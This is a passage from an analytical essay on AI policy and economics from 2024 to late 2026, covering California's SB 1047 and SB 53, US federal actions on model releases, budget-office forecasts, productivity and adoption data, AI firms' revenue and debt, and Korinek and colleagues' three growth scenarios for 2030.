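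Mowshowitz noted that Trump was the favourite to win the election and said people should assume that Biden's executive order on AI would be revoked. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test models, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard blamed the Republican promise on California's bill SB 1047, which he thought had made AI safety partisan. Mowshowitz replied that Trump had promised the repeal long before anyone was thinking about SB 1047. The dates support him, since Trump made the promise in December 2023 and State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024.

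SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

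Mowshowitz argued that the likely repeal strengthened the case for the bill. The best objection to a California law was that Washington could do the job better, and that objection fails if Washington does not intend to do it. He also thought the bill's support was secure, citing surveys in which at least 75 per cent of people backed it and votes in which usually at least 90 per cent of lawmakers did. By the final votes at the end of August, the majority had shrunk to about three to one.

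Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect in January 2026 without the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements. Mowshowitz was right that states would have a reason to act, but California settled for requiring disclosure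 instead of the duty to prevent harm that SB 1047 would have imposed.

### Britain, open weights and public opinion

Labour had just won a large majority in the British Parliament. It had promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. Mowshowitz reported that the party also planned to establish the country's AI Safety Institute in law and require AI companies to release safety data. He expected the new government to continue the goals of the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

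By December 2026 Britain still had no dedicated AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). Labour did act on a smaller promise in the same manifesto. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent.

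The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, published a statement in favour of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The FTC expected them to encourage innovation and competition. Mowshowitz noted that nothing in the statement was legally binding, and objected that it mentioned no reason for concern. The usual worry is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

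The Commerce Department did weigh the risks, in a study of open-weight models that Biden's order had requested. Its report of 30 July 2024 recommended monitoring the models for dangers but not restricting them for the time being. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models too. Neither administration adopted the restrictions that many people worried about catastrophic risks wanted.

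Mowshowitz believed that the public was on his side, and he cited a late June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI development. In the survey, 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Respondents also favoured slowing AI down over speeding it up, by 82 per cent to 8 per cent.

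The wording probably helped the cautious side. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few people would oppose. In another finding, 83 per cent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, which means only that they considered it possible. Mowshowitz suspected some slant, though not an egregious one, and admitted that nobody yet knew whether the issue would change anyone's vote. The similarity between the parties' responses is more informative than the level of support, since a loaded question would not necessarily affect Democrats and Republicans equally.

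### What official forecasters assumed

Acemoglu's modest forecast was close to official thinking. The Congressional Budget Office is the nonpartisan agency that prepares economic and budget projections for Congress. In February 2024 its report *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2024) projected that real GDP would grow by 2.0 per cent a year from 2026 to 2034. The agency expected underlying total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector to grow by 1.1 per cent a year, slightly above the 0.9 per cent of 2008 to 2023. In discussing uncertainty, it gave AI as an example of a technology that raises productivity growth in the long run but takes time to spread, and might even slow productivity growth while firms adopt it.

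The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published its first report on AI in December 2024, at the request of the House Budget Committee (2024). The report compared AI's possible effects on society to those of the steam engine and electrification, but its analysis was qualitative. The CBO (2024) was unsure even whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending.

The baseline included an estimate of AI's effect in February 2026, for the first time according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026), an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Lawder and Cowan (2026) of Reuters put the boost to GDP at about 0.1 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that adds up to almost exactly Acemoglu's estimate for GDP and about a sixth of Briggs's.

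The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) put average economic growth at 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036, a little below the rate projected two years earlier. In its full outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected faster productivity growth from generative AI to help offset slow growth in the labour force, which was held back by an ageing population and lower immigration.

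The Trump administration expected faster growth, of 3.0 per cent a year, according to the think tank AEI. Lawder and Cowan reported that it was citing AI's productivity gains as a reason to cut interest rates. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Columbia Gorge News that he would include "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" if he were writing a forecast. CSIS thought the budget office had already credited AI with too much, because there was not yet data showing that AI had caused the recent rise in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise found only a small effect so far.

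CSIS warned that if the recent rise in labour productivity proved temporary, federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected. But little of that sum depends on the allowance for AI. CSIS quoted the agency's rule of thumb that a change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves the ten-year deficit by roughly $300 billion.

The official figures show that Acemoglu was no outlier, though they don't show that he was right. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. Such a forecast can look modest even if the forecasters see a real chance of something extraordinary. If AI had a one in ten chance of causing explosive growth by 2036, the average of all possible outcomes would rise enormously, but the middle one would hardly move. Mowshowitz's complaint would then be about what the forecast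 leaves out, since Congress can't learn about the one case in ten from a single central number.

### Washington changes course

For its first year, Trump's second administration largely did what Mowshowitz had feared. In 2026 it began to intervene in the release of individual models. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the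 legal-affairs site Lawfare in October 2026, covered these events.

The title fairly describes what happened to Anthropic. Biden's order had required companies to report on their models but let the companies decide whether to release them. Trump revoked that order as a burden on innovation, and his administration later took two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January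 2027.

California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits, among other measures, and let the state attorney general enforce them in court, but the governor vetoed it. Mowshowitz had also predicted that federal law would not adopt the principles of Biden's order. The June order, the action against Anthropic and the accord all came from the executive branch, so a later president could abandon them as quickly as Trump abandoned Biden's order.

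## What the economy and the economists have shown since

### What AI can now do

In June 2024 Acemoglu doubted that AI models would improve quickly, and Covello told Goldman Sachs that he struggled to believe they would ever reason well enough to replace people. AI's progress in mathematics since then is evidence against both views. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case until 2025. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes the work. Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues cite another AI result, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, as a sign that AI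 is already speeding up research.

A theorem has a clear right answer, which Acemoglu thought machines could learn from. Medicine is a better test of his view, because his example of a hard task was finding the cause of a persistent cough. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study in *Science* in which its system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

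The patients were simulated and every case had a known answer, so the study leaves out much of a doctor's job. Its results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would stay weak wherever the right decision depends on context. Acemoglu was too pessimistic about the technology. His GDP figure could still be right, because proving a conjecture adds almost nothing to output, and a hospital can't use a diagnostic system until somebody has approved it, paid for it and accepted liability for its errors.

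### Output per hour

Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, partly because of investment in AI, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). Growth from that investment is poor evidence that AI makes work more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it.

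Carollo and colleagues published their review of the American evidence in November 2026, though they had finished most of the analysis in June. They examined investment, revenue, adoption and prices, and relied on existing research for jobs and productivity. They found that AI use was growing fast, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Its effects on total productivity and employment looked small. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but most of the rise came before generative AI had spread, so something else probably caused it. They still expected large and lasting gains because AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, is used by many people, prompts other inventions and keeps improving.

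The economist Alex Imas was more inclined to credit AI, writing in March that a large upward revision to the aggregate data showed signs of gains from it (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas 2026). The timing that Carollo and colleagues point to is a problem for this claim, since AI can't have caused an improvement that began before firms were using it. The weaker growth since then doesn't support his case either, although a few quarters prove little.

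AI's effect may be easier to see in a single industry. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows labour productivity in that sector growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This is compatible with a small national effect. If an industry produces 5 per cent of GDP and its productivity grows 4 points faster than before, national productivity growth rises by only about 0.2 points. The information sector is also hard to generalise from because it includes software companies. Some of its growth probably comes from selling AI, and that growth is little evidence of what the buyers gain.

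Acemoglu's forecast, at less than 0.07 points a year, would be invisible in data like these even if it were exactly right. Suppose that productivity growth varies by about 1 percentage point from year to year for unrelated reasons, and that we somehow know what its average would have been without AI. To tell an extra *g* points a year from chance, at the usual standard of two standard errors, we would need about

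(2 / *g*)²

years of data. For Acemoglu's estimate that is about 900 years. For Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of 0.68 points it is about nine years, and for an effect of 1.5 points, the size of Briggs's baseline, it is about two. So the statistics could in principle reveal a large effect fairly soon, but they will never confirm a tiny one. In practice they are slower than this, because nobody knows the growth rate without AI and because Briggs himself expected little effect in the first few years. What the figures do rule out is that explosive growth has already begun.

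### How firms are using it

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, used Census Bureau data to report that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. A year later the share was a quarter, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). But when central banks and a university asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions, 69 per cent of businesses reported using AI (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Firm size probably explains part of the gap, since most firms are tiny and larger ones adopt sooner. The 18 per cent of firms that used AI in late 2025 employed 32 per cent of workers.

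Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If the executives are right about this, Acemoglu's formula leaves out the larger part of the gains, because it counts only savings on existing tasks. But they may be wrong about the sources of the gains, since they also perceived larger gains than were measured.

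The effect on employment is clearest among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, tracks 4.6 million workers with the research arm of the payroll company ADP. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year. The wider labour market looks calm. Much depends, though, on how exposure is measured. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they disagreed most about the jobs that people think most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Measures of what AI could do gave higher figures than measures of what people used it for, which is much the same dispute as the one over Acemoglu's first two inputs.

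### Revenue and debt

In 2024, Covello thought investors might lose enthusiasm within 12 to 18 months if no important uses appeared. Revenue has grown far too quickly for that. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). That is a yearly rate of $68 billion, twenty times OpenAI's rate of $3.4 billion in June 2024.

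Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, about 3 per cent of revenue, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares), so the operating loss is a better guide to the business. Anthropic's spending commitments are more alarming. They total roughly $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is thirteen years of revenue at the current rate. Revenue growth had also slowed, from about 144 per cent a quarter to about 47 per cent.

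David Cahn's calculation for Sequoia amounts to multiplying Nvidia's data-centre sales for one quarter by sixteen. Those sales were $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, so the industry would have needed about $820 billion a year in revenue to justify the spending, up from $600 billion in June 2024. The requirement is probably higher now, since every further $10 billion of quarterly sales adds $160 billion to it. Anthropic's $68 billion would cover about a twelfth of the $820 billion. Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue would count some money twice, because part of that revenue is what Anthropic pays them for computing.

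So Cahn's gap remains, although sales have grown enough to make filling it seem less far-fetched. He expected computing to become cheap, but so far it hasn't. Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. Carollo and colleagues also found that prices of things data centres need, such as memory chips, had jumped enough to push up overall inflation. Chip owners do well in a shortage like this, but the railway investors in Cahn's comparison also did well until the tracks were finished.

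Much of the money for AI is now borrowed. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of it more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls. Mowshowitz had argued in 2024 that the market was undervaluing AI. The Bank's warning doesn't refute him, since looking for risks is part of a regulator's job, but the borrowing means that a fall in AI shares would now hurt more people than the shareholders.

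### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu won the Nobel Prize in economics in October 2024 for his work on institutions. His forecast for AI has barely changed. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that he expected AI to raise total factor productivity by roughly 0.55 per cent over the next decade. He thought firms would profitably automate about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term, raising GDP by 1 to 1.5 per cent. He considered about a fifth of the public discussion of AI intellectually serious.

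He still argues that automation pays off only where a machine does a task much more cheaply or much better than a person, and that the cost of fitting it into a firm can eat up a small advantage. That is true, but it makes his figure of 5 per cent harder to defend. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Aghion and Bunel's high figure for profitable automation, 80 per cent, required costs only to halve each year. With that figure and Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, the sum becomes:

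0.20 × 0.80 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.023

The gain would be 2.3 per cent. The 80 per cent figure may well be too high, because computing is only part of what an AI system costs, and the cost of reorganising a firm's work doesn't fall by two-thirds a year. But after two years of falling costs, the estimate should probably have changed.

Three weeks after that interview, on 13 July 2026, Acemoglu signed a statement that might seem to contradict it. Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Its first signatories were more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. They said that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. They saw risks, including large-scale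 job losses, and a chance of much higher living standards. They called for research and for institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people.

Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Within two days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signatories from the political left and right, including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen.

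The statement commits its signatories to very little. It contains no forecast, and someone who thinks the transformation unlikely could still agree that it "may" or "could" happen. Acemoglu commented on the need to "redirect AI" so that it works for workers and society. Lichtenberg said recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption, which is also consistent with a low estimate for productivity. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for AI that replaces people without adding much. If a machine does for $95 what a clerk did for $100, the clerk loses $100 in pay and the economy gains $5.

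All the same, the statement weakens Mowshowitz's charge that economists were ignoring what AI might become. Hundreds of them, including the one he attacked most often by implication, now say publicly that AI might outdo the Industrial Revolution. His complaint about Acemoglu's central forecast still stands, and the wider quarrel over Acemoglu's views continues. Knuchel (2026) reports in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* that The Economist sharply attacked Acemoglu for those views in the autumn.

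### Three paths to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the competing views into a single model of the American economy. The model calculates GDP, wages and unemployment in 2030 from the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which firms use it, and how much it raises productivity where they do.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
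|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity where used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
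| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model has GDP growing at 2 per cent a year and unemployment at 3.8 per cent. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts GDP at the start of 2030 at about $33.6 trillion without AI and $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario.

The modest scenario is very close to Acemoglu's forecast. In it, AI can affect 20 per cent of work, is used in 20 per cent of that work, and raises productivity there by 35 per cent, which cuts the labour needed by 26 per cent. Acemoglu's corresponding figures were 20, 23 and 27 per cent. The labour share is 60 per cent, compared with his 53.5. Korinek and colleagues reach this point in 2030, several years before he does. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI can affect 14 per cent of work and is used in 10 per cent of that work. With labour savings of 26 to 36 per cent, the same multiplication gives a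 productivity gain of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent already, between a third and a half of what Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. Both mid-2026 estimates are rough, since the 14 per cent comes from records of how people use Claude and the 10 per cent is a judgement based on business surveys.

The extreme scenario requires the share of all work done with AI to rise from 1.4 per cent to 30 per cent in three and a half years. Very few technologies have ever spread through firms so fast. The modest scenario requires a rise to only 4 per cent, which looks too low if adoption continues at anything like its recent pace. The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the calm in today's statistics is not evidence for one over another.

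In the extreme scenario the economy booms, but pay for office and professional workers ends up 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly 18 per cent of them are unemployed. Pay in all other occupations is a third higher, because people still have to do the physical work and there is much more of it. Total labour income hardly changes, and nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. These results depend on the assumption that robotics doesn't progress rapidly, and Korinek and colleagues give that omission as their main reason for stopping at 2030. They also assume that physical tasks hold research back, and they omit some of the ways in which better AI could speed up its own development, so AI's effect on research stays small. Shulman's argument for explosive growth relies on both rapid progress in robotics and a large effect of AI on research, so the model can't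 be used to test it.

Anthropic's research institute published the work, and Korinek was working at the company while on leave from the University of Virginia. A firm that sells AI has an interest in people taking dramatic scenarios seriously. However, Korinek and colleagues list every input, attach no probabilities, and thank Acemoglu for comments on a draft. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) confirms that the company would not say which future it thought most likely. The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected and fed the answers into the model. The median result was a GDP 8.6 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario, although about 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it.

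### Fast progress without an explosion

Some economists now accept nearly everything Mowshowitz believed about the technology but still reject the growth rates that AI researchers talk about. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline.

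They point out that standard theory allows for double-digit growth. If capital can replace labour everywhere, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. But automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things it made cheap. Firms would need customers and a reason to invest. AI would also have to transform research without causing cyber incidents that destroyed much of what it had created.

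The condition about spending is the most revealing. When something becomes very cheap, people usually spend a smaller part of their income on it, and further improvements then add less to GDP. Shulman accepted this but avoided the conclusion by assuming that machines would eventually do physical work as well. Moll and Imas doubt this will happen soon enough. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year up to 2033, which is a much safer claim than their baseline.

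That baseline is far above the forecasts of 2024. After a decade, an economy growing at 4.5 per cent a year would be about 27 per cent larger than one growing at 2 per cent, a gain roughly four times the one in Briggs's forecast. Moll and Imas, who are sceptics in the present argument, would have been among the optimists in June 2024.

Forecasters also disagree about when AI could take over most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The institute polled them in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics and medicine. The standard is also demanding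 because it covers every such occupation, and AI could add a great deal to GDP long before meeting it.
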